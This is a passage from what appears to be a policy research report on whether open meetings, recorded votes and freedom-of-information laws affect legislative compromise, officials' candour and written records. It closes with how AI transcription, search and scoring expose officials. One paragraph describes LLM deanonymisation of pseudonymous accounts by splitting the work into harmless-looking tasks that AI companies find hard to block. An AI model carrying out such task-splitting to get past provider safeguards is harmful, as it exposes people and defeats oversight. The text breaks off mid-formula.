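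A small average effect can also result from larger effects that cancel out. *It's Transparent*, a master's thesis (Weeks 2021), examines bills with sponsors from both parties between 2010 and 2016. Its results suggest that primary elections may encourage or discourage such cooperation depending on whether committees meet in the open. Harden and Kirkland looked for differences among states and found little, so the thesis is at most a reason for further study.

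### Lobbyists, voters and lenders

Open meetings seem to do little to improve representation or voters' knowledge. Harden (2020), in *Does Transparency Improve Political Representation?*, reports that state policy follows public opinion about equally well whether or not the legislature meets in the open. Kirkland and Harden (2022), in *The Illusion of Accountability*, extended the work to citizens and interest groups. According to the University of Notre Dame, where Harden teaches, they found that people in open states were more satisfied with their government but no better informed. In surveys from 2012 to 2020, some were less likely to know which party controlled their state's lower chamber.

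Interest groups did respond to open meetings. More of them register to lobby in states with open legislatures, and they donate more to sitting legislators there. Harden told the university that open meetings make it easier for lobbyists to do their jobs.

If lobbyists gain so much from open meetings, it is surprising that neither the legislature's output nor its fit with public opinion changes. One possible explanation is that most lobbying concerns details, such as a licensing rule for dentists or a tax break for one warehouse, that would never show up in a count of bills or an index of public opinion. Another is that lobbyists mostly cancel one another out.

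*Legislative Transparency and Credit Risk* (Harden, Kirkland and Shea, 2021) found that between 1995 and 2010, investors came to see a state's general obligation bonds, which are backed by its taxing power, as less risky after its legislature gained an exemption from the open-meeting law. This suggests that closed legislatures are better at making painful budget decisions, though the study of compromise found no difference in late budgets. On that study's coding, the same four states account for every closure in the period. Lenders' interests also differ from citizens', because lenders benefit when a legislature can quietly raise taxes or cut services to pay its debts, whatever residents think.

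### A Swiss chamber that made its votes easy to check

Switzerland's parliament provides a cleaner test, though of voting rather than discussion. The 46 members of its upper house, the Council of States, voted by show of hands until 2014. Anyone could watch the votes on video from 2006, but finding out how a particular member had voted required searching through recordings. After embarrassing counting errors, the chamber switched to electronic voting in spring 2014 and began publishing lists of how each member voted on certain questions, including the final passage of bills. The reform made votes that were already public easy to check.

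Benesch, Bütler and Hofer (2018), in *Transparency in parliamentary voting*, used the lower house for comparison because it had published every member's votes since 2007. Both chambers vote on the same final text, usually on the same day, so differences between bills cannot explain the results. They recovered the upper house's earlier votes by watching the videos. Their data cover about 300 final votes and nearly 68,000 individual decisions between 2011 and 2015.

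Before the reform, members of the upper house broke with their party about 10% of the time, a rate 5.8 points higher than in the lower house. The reform cut the upper house's rate by 1.9 points, or about a fifth. This estimate is imprecise on its own, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Journalists were already searching the videos for miscounts in the winter session of 2012, and counting that session as exposed to scrutiny raises the estimate to 2.9 points.

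The differences among members are better evidence than the average change. Retiring members broke with their party as often as before, while those seeking re-election did so 2.7 percentage points less often. Members with safe seats moved toward the party line more than those who had won narrowly. Most cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, send two members to the upper house, often from different parties. When their parties disagreed, the chance that the two voted the same way fell by 22.6 percentage points.

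Members in close races had the most reason to worry about voters, but they moved least towards their parties. The extra discipline therefore probably came from party leaders, who decide on nominations and help pay for campaigns. Benesch, Bütler and Hofer (2016), in *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting*, an earlier version of the paper, explain that parties knew how to use the new records immediately, while the media were slow to start using them. The records gave parties a way to monitor their members, but voters hardly used their new right to see them.

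Final votes are only a partial test of compromise. The bargaining is over by then and only about one in a hundred bills fails, so a member who votes no is usually making a statement. Most of the added party discipline came from members joining their party in voting no, especially in the two large parties at the left and right ends of the chamber. That is posturing more than gridlock, but members who feel they must oppose each other's bills in public may find it harder to work together on the next one.

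There is also a case for party discipline. Voters who cannot follow individual members can at least know what a party stands for, and a member who keeps defecting makes the party label less useful. However, none of the Swiss members and party secretaries whom the researchers interviewed said that discipline benefited voters.

The Swiss reform made only votes public, so it adds to the doubt Fehrler and Hughes's experiment raised about publishing votes while keeping discussions private.

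### Redaction in the EU Council

A legislature can also respond to a disclosure rule by limiting what it releases. In the Council of the European Union, national ministers negotiate and adopt EU laws. A 2001 regulation gave the public much wider access to the Council's records. Cross and Bølstad (2015), in *Openness and censorship in the European Union*, measured how quickly the Council released records between 1999 and 2009 and how much it blacked out. The regulation brought a large, sudden increase in openness, but the arrival of new member states in 2004 and 2007 interrupted it.

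Cross (2013), in *Transparency in the Council of the European Union has increased*, found that the increase in transparency was confined to the least controversial negotiations. The more governments disagreed about a law, the more likely the Council's staff were to withhold some or all of a record, presumably to protect the talks.

It is hard to tell from the Council whether openness damages compromise, because comparing its open negotiations with its closed ones would mean comparing easy laws with hard ones. But the Council's habits do show that people who run negotiations think exposure is harmful, at least to themselves.

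The bargaining also happens where outsiders have little access. Officials work out the Council's position in closed working parties, and negotiators from the Council and the European Parliament then settle the text in small private meetings called trilogues. The EU's General Court has ruled that Parliament must in principle release trilogue documents on request, even while talks continue, according to Statewatch's *Reporting on openness and secrecy in the EU since 1992*. Statewatch, which campaigns for civil liberties, complains that most working-party documents are still closed to the public.

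### Did the reforms of the 1970s damage Congress?

The most heated debate about openness and compromise concerns the US Congress. For most of its history, the House of Representatives amended bills in a special sitting called the Committee of the Whole, which kept no record of how individual members voted. Committees normally drafted bills in private. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 let members demand recorded votes in the Committee of the Whole and made committee meetings open by default. The House introduced electronic voting in 1973 and full television coverage in 1979, and the Senate allowed television cameras in 1986.

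D'Angelo and Ranalli (2019), in *The Dark Side of Sunlight*, blame these changes for much of what is wrong with Congress. Liberal Democrats pushed the 1970 reforms through to weaken the conservative southerners who ran the committees. With votes on the record, a member could tell a chairman that constituents were watching, and allied groups such as labor unions could check that members kept their promises. The strategy worked for a few years. In 1971 the liberals finally cut off money for a supersonic airliner, after environmental groups pressured members.

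Business groups then copied the method. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, sent staff to sit in committee rooms and had its members bombard wavering legislators with calls and letters. The number of firms with registered lobbyists in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to 2,445 in 1982. Lobbyists need to see how legislators vote to tell whether their money or threats worked. The Regulatory Review's *The Changing Meaning of Transparency* (2018) reports the legal scholar David Pozen's similar argument that the 1970 Act made it easier for industry to track legislators' votes and then influence them.

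D'Angelo and Ranalli think the same records strengthened the parties. Tip O'Neill, the Democratic speaker from 1977 to 1987, kept detailed notes on how his members voted. In 2012 the Republican speaker John Boehner took committee seats from four members because of their voting records and warned the rest that the leadership was watching. Recorded votes also gave members a reason to propose amendments that were bound to fail, only to force opponents to cast votes that would look bad in campaign advertisements.

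The best example for defenders of secrecy is the Tax Reform Act of 1986. Lobbyists packed the committee rooms to protect their clients' loopholes until the chairmen closed the meetings. The resulting law ended about $60 billion a year in tax breaks. Bob Packwood, who chaired the Senate's tax-writing committee, said that "in the back room, the senators can vote their conscience".

In 2018 the Florida Senate approved by voice vote a two-year halt to sales of AR-15-style rifles. A voice vote does not record how each senator voted. When the senators had to repeat the vote with names recorded, they rejected the halt. This suggests that recording names may have changed some votes, but the result of a voice vote depends on what the presiding officer hears, so nobody can be sure that any senator switched.

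Binder and Lee (2013) make a more limited case in *Making Deals in Congress*, a chapter in *Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin, 2013), a report for the American Political Science Association. Legislators have to justify every concession to their constituents, and leaders have to keep their party's supporters happy and protect its image, so they benefit from negotiating in private. Secrecy also makes it easier to combine issues. For example, a farm-state member may give way on immigration in return for drought relief, a trade that looks bad to anyone who sees only half of it. LegBranch's *Is Too Much Transparency Crippling Congressional Deal-Making?* (2016) notes that Congress has full discretion to mix subjects in one law, which makes such trades possible.

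The main example is the 2011 attempt by President Obama and House Speaker John Boehner to agree on a large budget deal. According to SSRC's *Closed-Door Compromise*, the talks began in private, but leaks made both men wary of their own supporters. In the same volume, Warren, Mansbridge and colleagues say that closed doors, long careers in office and side-payments can all help negotiators find deals nobody had thought of beforehand. They add that each of these can conflict with democratic principles, so a legislature needs to justify using them.

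Bass, Brian and Eisen (2014), in *Why Critics of Transparency Are Wrong*, reply that members of Congress can already talk in private, since no rule makes two members hold a conversation in public. They blame the deadlock on money, primaries and party leaders who refuse to hold votes on bills that would pass. In October 2013, for example, the government shut down for 16 days although a majority of the House would have voted to keep it open. In their view, the Super Committee of 2011, which negotiated in secret, failed because its members disagreed about taxes.

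Bass and colleagues also counted laws. The House enacted an average of 492 per two-year Congress from 1973 to 1978, before the cameras, and 399 from 1979 to 1984. The average then rose to 411 over the next three Congresses and fell to 164 after 2011. The Senate enacted about as many laws in the three Congresses after its cameras arrived as in the three before. Bass and colleagues conclude that television had little to do with the steep drop, which came a quarter of a century later.

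The count is a fair answer to the claim about cameras, but it doesn't answer D'Angelo and Ranalli well because it starts in 1973, after Congress had begun to record votes and open its committees. Bass and colleagues also point to 2009 and 2010, when Congress passed major laws on health care and financial regulation under the same openness rules. But the majority party was then large enough to pass much legislation on its own, so those years are weak evidence about compromise. Binder made this point about party control in Brookings' *The Limits of Legislative Transparency*, and added that openness has drawbacks for negotiators even if it isn't the main cause of deadlock.

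D'Angelo and Ranalli have a similar problem with timing. The early 1970s also brought a wave of environmental and consumer regulation, which gave businesses a new reason to lobby, and in 1974 Congress authorised the political action committees that collect campaign money. They acknowledge both. Nobody can separate these causes by studying Congress alone, but comparing the 50 states can help. Kirkland and Harden's evidence from the states supports D'Angelo and Ranalli on lobbyists but not on gridlock or partisanship. The Swiss evidence suggests that D'Angelo and Ranalli are right about parties when records reveal votes that were previously hard to check. Open-meeting laws let the public into meetings, but the 1970 Act also put votes on record, which D'Angelo and Ranalli consider the most important part of the reform. The state results may not apply to that part.

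### Where the bargaining went

Both sides of the argument over Congress agree that serious deals still happen in private. D'Angelo and Ranalli cite the 1990 clean-air amendments and a 2015 Medicare law, which members negotiated behind closed doors, as proof that secrecy works. Bass and colleagues would take the same examples as proof that openness rules leave enough room for private negotiation. If negotiators can move to private talks, an open-meeting law changes where they bargain, and Harden and Kirkland would find no effect on the outcome.

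Some state legislatures that are legally open still seem to bargain in private. Mulroy (2015), in *Sunshine's Shadow*, notes that the legislatures of Kansas and Tennessee had both met in secret within the previous two years. Harden and Kirkland count both states as open since the early 1970s. They also appear to count a legislature as closed if it exempts only its party caucuses, as Rhode Island does. Their comparison of open and closed states therefore sometimes compares two legislatures that both bargain in private, though the law permits it in only one. Pozen similarly thinks that federal agencies have given up holding meetings and using advisory committees to avoid the trouble of opening them to the public.

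Moving negotiations from committee meetings to dinners has drawbacks that bill counts would not measure. Minority members and newcomers are easier to leave out of a dinner, and rank may matter more there, as in the pre-meetings that Swank and Visser describe.

If bargaining has moved out of official sessions, AI that transcribes and summarises those sessions should have little effect on the deals. It should make the sessions more scripted, as happened at the Federal Reserve after 1993. The danger would come when private negotiations are also recorded, for example by an AI notetaker on a video call between two members, or when members' messages are searched under a state records law. AI might also compare successive drafts of a bill with members' diaries, donors and votes to reconstruct a trade that nobody recorded. The state laws never did anything like this, so their small effects don't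 show that it would be harmless.

### Whether anyone was watching

Another possible explanation is that almost nobody attended the open meetings. The surveys in Kirkland and Harden's book fit this explanation, since people in open states knew no more about their legislatures than people elsewhere. The Swiss chamber's history fits it too. The chamber put its debates on video in 2006, and a study by Stadelmann and others, cited by Benesch and colleagues, found no change in how well its collective decisions served voters. Members changed their behaviour eight years later, when people could check a published list instead of watching hours of footage. In Vietnam, too, web pages about delegates had an effect only where many people could get online.

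Cross and Umansky point out in *European Union legislative negotiations, transparency in decision making, and democratic oversight* that Council records do not help outsiders who cannot read the language the records are written in. Machine translation now removes much of that obstacle at almost no cost.

Lobbyists complicate this explanation. They have the strongest motive to watch a legislature, and open states had more of them, yet the measures of compromise barely changed. Perhaps lobbyists punish members over single clauses and do not care whether the parties get along. If so, there was always some scrutiny, but it was narrow, because sending someone to sit through a committee meeting is worthwhile only for a group with money at stake.

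On this view, AI could produce effects that 50 years of open-meeting laws did not, without any change in the law. The Swiss reform gives a rough idea of how large they might be. When votes became easy to check, about a fifth of defections from the party disappeared. American legislatures have long recorded many of their votes, so AI would mostly make what members say in committee newly searchable. Party leaders and interest groups would probably be the first to use this material, as parties were in Switzerland. The National Rifle Association, the gun owners' lobby, already rates legislators by their votes, and a group with far less money could use AI to rate them by every remark about guns in ten years of hearings.

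Who uses the tools matters as much as how many people do. Members of the Swiss chamber who had narrowly won their seats moved less towards their parties, probably because they had to think about voters. If AI gave ordinary residents a short, accurate weekly account of what their representative did, it could move members back towards what their districts want. That might make compromise easier for members whose voters want a deal.

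Bass and colleagues would expect AI to have a much smaller effect. If money, primaries and party leaders cause deadlock, a fully searchable legislature should pass about as many bills as it does now. Researchers could test these predictions as AI tools spread by comparing legislatures that must meet in the open with those that are exempt. If openness did little harm before AI only because few people were watching, party-line voting should rise and bills with sponsors from both parties should become rarer, mainly in the open legislatures. If legislators were already bargaining in private, both measures should change little in either group, but speeches in open sessions should grow longer and more careful.

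## What officials and inquiries say about open meetings and written advice

Records of bills and votes cannot show ideas that people decided not to mention. Participants may know about those ideas, so since the 1980s researchers and official inquiries have asked commissioners, ministers and civil servants how openness laws changed the way they work.

The answers often merge three claims: that officials write less, that they say less to one another, and that their decisions get worse. In 2015, Robert Hazell of the Constitution Unit at University College London, which did much of the British research, briefed Lord Burns, the chair of a government-appointed commission reviewing Britain's FOI law. According to the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell* (2015), Hazell similarly divided the chilling effect into less thorough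 advice, less frank discussion among ministers and poorer official records.

Each claim can be true without the others. A minister who phones a colleague instead of emailing writes less but may speak more freely. A commission that meets in public may keep a perfect transcript of a discussion in which everyone spoke cautiously. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on the law. Britain's FOI law covers recorded information, so an official who wants privacy has a reason to talk rather than write. Exemption 5 usually protects memos from disclosure in the United States, which gives an American commissioner a reason to write.

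### American commissioners who stopped meeting

David Welborn, William Lyons and Larry Thomas studied the Sunshine Act for the Administrative Conference in 1984, eight years after Congress passed it. They found that commission members met less often, settled more business on paper, used staff as go-betweens, and talked among themselves in groups too small to form a quorum.

Commissioners find it harder to think together when they can talk only in pairs or through aides. Five commissioners in a meeting all hear the same arguments at once. In pairs, they need ten conversations for everyone to speak to everyone else, and no commissioner hears how two colleagues answer each other. An aide can report a commissioner's conclusion but may not know how firmly the commissioner holds it.

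The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended in 1984 that agency members have some chance to discuss the broad outlines of policy in closed meetings, if the talks were preliminary or the subject would come up in public before a final decision. When ACUS reviewed the Government in the Sunshine Act again in 2014, it reported that 14 of 32 agencies surveyed settled more than 75% of their matters by notational voting, in which members vote in writing without meeting. Officials repeated many earlier complaints. Some did not know whether the Act let them brainstorm, and some thought it made working as a group harder. The problem is worst in agencies with only three members, where two are a quorum and any serious conversation between them can count as a meeting.

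The same officials said they could generally get their work done under the Act. The figure for notational voting also doesn't show how important the matters decided on paper were. An agency that votes on paper on 90 routine licences and meets in public over ten contested rules settles 90% of its matters by notation, and the public loses little. If it voted on paper only on the ten rules, the figure would fall to 10%, but the public would see none of the important decisions being made. Open-government advocates told the Conference that some agencies were undermining the spirit of the Act, while agencies replied that they could not take every substantive decision in a full meeting. The survey can't show who is right, or how much agencies relied on paper before 1976, so some of this voting may have nothing to do with the Act.

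In 1995 a special committee of the Conference proposed a trial. For five to seven years, some agencies could meet privately if they published a detailed summary within five days. In return, they would stop using notational voting on important matters and regularly hold public meetings where members could address what they had discussed in private. The trial never took place. Hernandez's *Revamping Of Federal Sunshine Act Halted* reported at the time that the Conference lost its funding before the committee could present its findings. In 2014 the Conference was still interested in a trial, noting that it would provide evidence on whether private meetings help members work together.

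### Who complains about open meetings

The Council for Education Policy Research and Improvement, a Florida state advisory body, emailed school and college leaders to ask whether the state's open-meeting law had a positive, negative or no effect on how their boards worked. Its *Survey on Florida's Government-in-the-Sunshine Law* reports 42 replies, of which 17 were positive, 17 were negative and eight reported no impact. Answers differed widely by job.

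| Who replied | Positive | Negative | No impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| School board chairs | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| School district superintendents | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Community college trustee chairs | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Community college presidents | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| University trustee chairs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| University presidents | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Superintendents run school districts for the boards that hire them. The open meetings law stops board members from agreeing on something privately and then presenting it to the superintendent as settled, and one superintendent praised it for discouraging decisions outside meetings. Several chairs of college boards complained that because trustees could not talk to one another between meetings, the college's administrators controlled what the board knew. One said the law tended to cover up problems. If the chairs are right, a law about accountability makes board members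 less able to supervise the people they employ.

The numbers are too small to conclude much more than that. The Council did not report how many people it had asked, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. In its questionnaire, the Council also asked only people who answered negatively to suggest changes, which helps explain why complaints outnumber compliments.

Many of the complaints have little to do with candour. Boards said that the price of land goes up when the seller can hear how much they want it, and that good candidates for college president do not apply because their current employers would find out. The complaints about evaluating a president or superintendent bear more directly on candour, because trustees hesitated to discuss poor performance in public. At least one school board had its members write separate evaluations, which an attorney then collated,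 so nobody had to defend a judgement to a colleague. Another respondent wanted to discuss "vision and philosophies" without the press treating every remark as final, much as George Mason had wanted in 1787.

### British officials and the written record

*The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government* (Hazell, Worthy and Glover, 2010), the largest British study, examined whether the law had achieved its aims and what other effects it had. Hazell told Burns that the Constitution Unit had asked about the chilling effect in interviews with 100 people for that study, and with 20 more when it advised the Information Commissioner, the regulator who hears FOI complaints, on how departments make policy. Ministers strongly believed in the effect, while officials were more balanced and knew that any one piece of advice was unlikely to be requested. Hazell had found no strong evidence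 that the law directly caused a chill, and he thought that shrinking budgets and the move to electronic files also explained why records had got worse.

*The Impact of Freedom of Information on Whitehall*, which draws on interviews, media coverage, case law and official documents, found that the law was "not powerful enough to do much good or much ill" and that leaks did more damage than FOI. The Constitution Unit also studied councils and saw a chilling effect in a few politically sensitive cases, according to Local Government Lawyer's *FOI boosts local government transparency but yet to affect leadership*.

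Some officials may even write more. Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, reports that civil servants took record-keeping more seriously after the law came in, because they thought lacking a record would cause them more trouble than having one. This effect applies to people whose job is to keep files. Worthy also notes that departments have not suddenly started using the exemptions for policy advice more often. That is weaker evidence of continued record-keeping than it looks, because departments can only withhold documents that exist. If officials had stopped writing things down, use of the exemptions would probably have stayed level or fallen.

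Worthy is less reassuring about senior politicians. Three former prime ministers, Tony Blair, David Cameron and Liz Truss, have complained that FOI law makes it harder to govern. Their complaints prove little, but an inquiry in Northern Ireland found that people had deliberately not kept records of meetings in order to frustrate FOI requests. The inquiry was investigating a scheme that subsidised renewable heating so generously that some businesses could profit by burning more fuel.

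The most quoted British example concerns the talks that produced the coalition government of 2010. Lord O'Donnell, then the head of the civil service, described them in the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Oral Evidence Session 20 January 2016 transcript* (2016). The negotiators asked him whether civil servants' notes of the talks could be released under FOI. He said that exemptions existed but were subject to a public interest test, and that he could not promise anything. They decided to have "no civil servants in the room, therefore we have no records". When Jack Straw, a former minister who sat on the commission, asked whether he had taken legal advice first, O'Donnell said he had not, because he would not have trusted it.

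The story is good evidence that the law can keep discussions out of the written record, but not that anyone held back in conversation. With nobody taking notes, the parties could speak as bluntly as they liked, and they reached a deal within days. The lack of notes hurt people who later wanted to know what each side had promised, perhaps including the negotiators.

### Messages that officials wrote and then deleted

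Phone messaging complicates the claim that officials write less. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers and their advisers discussed a great deal on WhatsApp. Vaughan Gething, then Wales's health minister, later described it as a substitute for talking in a corridor. Corridor conversations used to leave no trace, according to The Political Quarterly, so the messages created a record that would not otherwise exist. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry received about 250 WhatsApp conversations, and the messages of Matt Hancock, the health secretary, came to more than 100,000.

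Some participants then deleted their messages. Gething told one group that he was deleting its messages because "they can be captured in an FoI". In another chat, Scotland's national clinical director called deletion a pre-bed ritual just after someone had mentioned FOI. These remarks show that participants wrote candidly but did not want their messages kept. They are better evidence than most interviews because officials made them to colleagues at the time and had no reason to impress a researcher.

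Fear of disclosure was not always why officials used private or disappearing messages. Martin Reynolds, a senior aide to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, turned on disappearing messages in a group that passed on information from Johnson, and the inquiry could not obtain the later messages. PoliticsHome (2024) reports that Reynolds could not remember why he did it. He thought he might have been worried about colleagues leaking screenshots, and said that officials had recorded the important information elsewhere. In 2022 the Information Commissioner found that ministers and staff at the health department had used private channels extensively. He did not think they did so to avoid FOI, but he warned that it put records at risk.

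Officials now also write to AI chatbots. Worthy mentions an FOI request that revealed the policy advice a British minister had been getting from ChatGPT. A naive question that a minister might once have asked a private secretary face to face leaves a written record when typed into ChatGPT.

### Why a missing record is hard to count

An inquiry can recover some deleted messages from other people's phones, but an unrecorded conversation is much harder to find, even for a researcher with full access to the archive.

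Suppose a department held 100 important discussions a year before an FOI law and took minutes of 80. Ten years later it takes minutes of 60. If it still holds 100 discussions, the share it records has fallen from 80% to 60%. If it has lost staff and holds only 75, it still records 80% of them. The archive is identical in both cases, so a researcher needs an independent list of discussions, such as ministers' diaries or phone logs, to tell them apart.

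Public inquiries can get such lists and make witnesses explain the gaps. But governments set up inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so the inquiries examine the places where people had the most to hide. The Northern Irish heating inquiry found deliberate gaps in the record of one failing scheme, but that finding can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are in schemes that went well.

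Even if a decline in written records were proven, freedom of information (FOI) law might not be the cause. A committee of MPs that reviewed the law in 2012 pointed out that officials might avoid paper because they expected a public inquiry to publish it. Researchers could separate these causes with a method like the one Hansen and colleagues used for the Federal Reserve. The law began to cover Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, in March 2015. If its managers started writing shorter minutes that year while a comparable public body already under the law did not, FOI would be a likely reason.

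### How often advice came out

The 2016 *Independent Freedom of Information Commission Report*, by Britain's Independent Commission on Freedom of Information, allows a rough estimate of the risk officials faced of having a refusal overruled. Central government received more than 400,000 requests between 2005 and 2015, and departments used section 35, the exemption for policy-making, more than 8,000 times. Requesters took 213 of those refusals to the Information Commissioner, who wholly or partly overruled the department in 90 cases, or about one in 90 of all section 35 refusals. A tribunal later reconsidered some of those decisions.

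The risk was higher for some officials than this average implies, because people ask about the subjects they care about. It was also hard to predict, since the tribunal reached the opposite conclusion to the Commissioner in 11 of the 48 appeals it heard about section 36, the exemption for other discussions. Hazell found that officials were especially worried by one case, in which the Commissioner ordered the release of Cabinet minutes on the Iraq war. Ministers vetoed the release, so the disclosure that worried officials had not happened.

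Lord Burns told O'Donnell that he had read many of the rulings and struggled to find clear cases in which releasing frank discussions had done damage. O'Donnell answered that the harm came from uncertainty, because nobody could know in advance what would be released. The commission agreed with O'Donnell in its report, reasoning that even though most advice is never requested, officials cannot know which advice will be.

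This argument is right about officials' incentives but overstates their effect. Officials also cannot know which email a colleague will leak or a court will demand, yet they keep writing emails. The size of the risk must matter to them at some level, or the officials Hazell interviewed would have been as alarmed as the ministers. The risk may not stay small. Annual requests grew from 26,000 in 2005 to more than 70,000 in 2023, according to Worthy, and AI that drafts requests and reads the replies would make requesting information even easier.

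### Why officials' own accounts mislead

The MPs who reviewed the law in 2012 had the same difficulty with their witnesses. They received 140 written submissions and heard from 37 people, according to Parallel Parliament's *Freedom of Information Debate* (2013). Carter (2012), in *The Post-Legislative Review of the Freedom of Information Act*, reports that O'Donnell told them about ministers who had switched to phone calls, and that Straw spoke of meetings without minutes. The MPs could not say with any certainty that the law had caused a chill, but they saw no reason why former ministers and senior officials would raise the problem unless they believed in it, and gave their views some weight (UK Government, *Government Response to the Justice Committee's Report*).

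Witnesses can be sincere and still be wrong about this. Politicians have reasons to dislike a law that embarrasses them, and saying that it harms good government sounds more dignified than calling it a nuisance. Many witnesses also described what other people did or predicted what would happen. Someone who stops taking notes may blame FOI when the real reason is a leak, an inquiry or an impatient boss. Democratic Audit's *The Governments Freedom of Information commission tilts the political discussion* points out that O'Donnell offered only isolated examples when pressed.

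Interviews can also miss a real effect. Few civil servants will tell a researcher that they water down their advice, because giving frank advice is the core of their job. They also have reason not to admit destroying a document after someone has requested it, since doing so to prevent its release is a criminal offence in Britain. People may not notice that they have become more careful over ten years, and those who joined after the law came in have no earlier experience to compare. O'Donnell made a good point when he told the commission that his fears were hard to test because they concerned "acts of omission". The Constitution Unit also accepted that hard evidence of a chill would be difficult to find even if one existed.

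Lord Kerslake, who like O'Donnell had been head of the civil service, reached the opposite conclusion. He thought that any chilling effect was "largely in their own heads, not in the reality". Press Gazette reports that he considered leaks by ministers and special advisers a far greater problem. He also criticised the commission for being made up mostly of people who had spent their lives defending institutions.

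Even if Kerslake is right, a mistaken fear of disclosure can still make officials less frank. In its reply to the MPs, the British government worried that the perception of weak protection could become self-perpetuating and affect advice and record-keeping. By that reasoning, the former prime ministers who say publicly that FOI makes frankness dangerous may be causing some of the damage themselves. The MPs suggested that the most senior officials tell their staff plainly that the law already protected them.

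### Whether decisions got worse

The claim that decisions got worse matters most but has the least evidence. O'Donnell feared that ministers had avoided commissioning some analysis, including contingency plans, and that officials had become cautious about which options they explored. Kent County Council told the commission that if risk assessments routinely became public, staff might keep risks "in their heads" and managers would be caught off guard. Both concerns are plausible, but O'Donnell named no decision that had suffered, and the council was describing what might happen. Campaigners for open government replied that publishing risks makes them harder to ignore. The commission recommended no extra protection for risk assessments.

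The commission did want stronger protection for advice after a decision. According to the Information Commissioner's guidance, officials no longer needed a safe space for deliberation once the government had decided. The commission disagreed, because people who expect publication the day after a decision will be careful the day before it. It also thought that ministers would face criticism for rejecting advice, and that officials would have to defend in public a policy they had opposed in private. Like Stasavage's negotiators, these officials would fear seeming disloyal, so delaying release would help only partly. The commission based its view on reasoning about incentives and on its reading of the debates in Parliament, and did not compare decisions made under more and less protection.

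The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticized how ministers made decisions in its report on core decision-making, published on November 20, 2025, according to its *Inquiry Module Reports* page. According to *The Political Quarterly*, the inquiry linked informal messaging to poorer decisions and to ministers' understanding of the advice they received. But this does not show that openness made decisions worse. Ministers used WhatsApp mainly because it was quick during an emergency, and it probably would have been just as bad for explaining epidemiology without an FOI law. Openness would be to blame only for the effects of any discussion that moved there to avoid disclosure.

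Frank private advice did no good in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax service wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay their benefits. In 2017 one of its legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote an internal memo saying that the service had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Dutch governments had generally refused to show parliament such advice, arguing that officials need to speak freely. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and that year began publishing officials' decision memos along with its letters to parliament.

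As far as anyone can tell, Palmen's candour depended on the same privacy that later protected the people who ignored her. The interviews cannot establish whether an adviser in her position would write the same memo today, knowing that parliament might read it within weeks. The Dutch change makes the question easier to study, because researchers can compare the published memos with older ones from the same ministries and look for vaguer wording or missing objections and options.

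## AI systems that already record, search and judge officials

The Dutch government decided to publish its officials' memos and could decide to stop. AI exposes officials without any such decision, because it makes records that were already public or available on request much easier to get and read. Residents, journalists and anti-corruption investigators use it this way, and some political appointees may too. They have produced counts of requests, appeals, hearings and convictions, but no measure of deliberation.

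### How a record stops being obscure

The idea of practical obscurity entered American law through a dispute over one family's police records. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press recounts how requesters asked the FBI for the Medico brothers' rap sheets, which list arrests and convictions, and sued in 1979 when it withheld some of them. The FBI released the files of the brothers who had died, which eventually left only the file on Charles, the last one living, in dispute. In *United States Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court let the FBI withhold that file, although anyone could have found the same information elsewhere. The US Department of Justice quotes the Court's reasoning that "a strong privacy interest inheres in the nondisclosure of compiled computerized information".

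The ruling protects people in police files, and officials who speak at a public meeting would have trouble relying on it. It also governs only what the government releases. If AI can build a compilation like the FBI's from scattered public records, people won't need the government to release its own.

The Society of American Archivists' glossary entry on *practical obscurity* lists travel, the passage of time and poor indexing as the usual barriers to reading a public record. The internet removed the need to travel. Ardia's *Privacy and Court Records* describes how this affected court files, which can contain Social Security numbers and the names of sexual assault victims. AI mostly removes the indexing barrier, in several steps.

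Until recently nobody took minutes of most phone calls and small meetings, so FOI requesters had no record to ask for. An AI notetaker that joins a video call produces a transcript, which they can request.

Transcribing meetings saves only some of the effort of reviewing them. A council that meets 24 times a year for four hours at a time makes 960 hours of recordings in a decade. At 150 spoken words a minute, that is about 8.6 million words. A resident who reads 250 words a minute would need 576 hours to read them all, or more than 14 weeks of full-time work.

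Language models make officials' recorded remarks easier to find. Older search tools could find only exact words, so a search for "bus lane" would miss a councillor's complaint about "that scheme on Mill Road". A language model can find the complaint and give its date.

AI can then compare everything one person has said and search systematically for the contradictions that Rufus King feared in 1787. It will also report some that do not exist. If a councillor has made 20 recorded statements on each of 25 subjects, there are 4,750 pairs of statements on the same subject. Software that wrongly reports a contradiction in one pair out of 200 will produce about 24 false ones, and an opponent could use any of them in a leaflet.

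Scoring reduces a record to a number. TheyWorkForYou, a British website run by the charity mySociety, used to list how many written questions each member of parliament had asked. Alex Parsons of mySociety told the House of Commons Procedure Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that the site dropped the counts in 2020 but that many people still believe it shows them, so the counts may still influence what members do. A member can raise such a count by asking more questions. AI can also score tone, consistency or party loyalty, and members who do not know what lowers such a score may avoid anything that might lower it.

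### What AI can infer and what it guesses

AI can infer more about officials than they have openly said. According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people on a large scale. The method uses publicly available models and breaks the work into harmless-looking tasks such as summarising, searching and ranking, so AI companies would find it hard to block. A civil servant who criticises a policy online under a false name has good reason to worry about being identified.

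AI systems are less reliable at working out what somebody privately thinks or plans. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, invented 16 firms with known secrets and public records, and put 128 questions about them to six systems, four of them language models. For 56 of the questions, no system ever gave the correct answer. Always choosing the most common answer would get 26% of the individual answers right, and such guessing accounted for most of every system's score.

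Al Ameen separates reading from guessing with a formula:

share of correct answers = L × R + G

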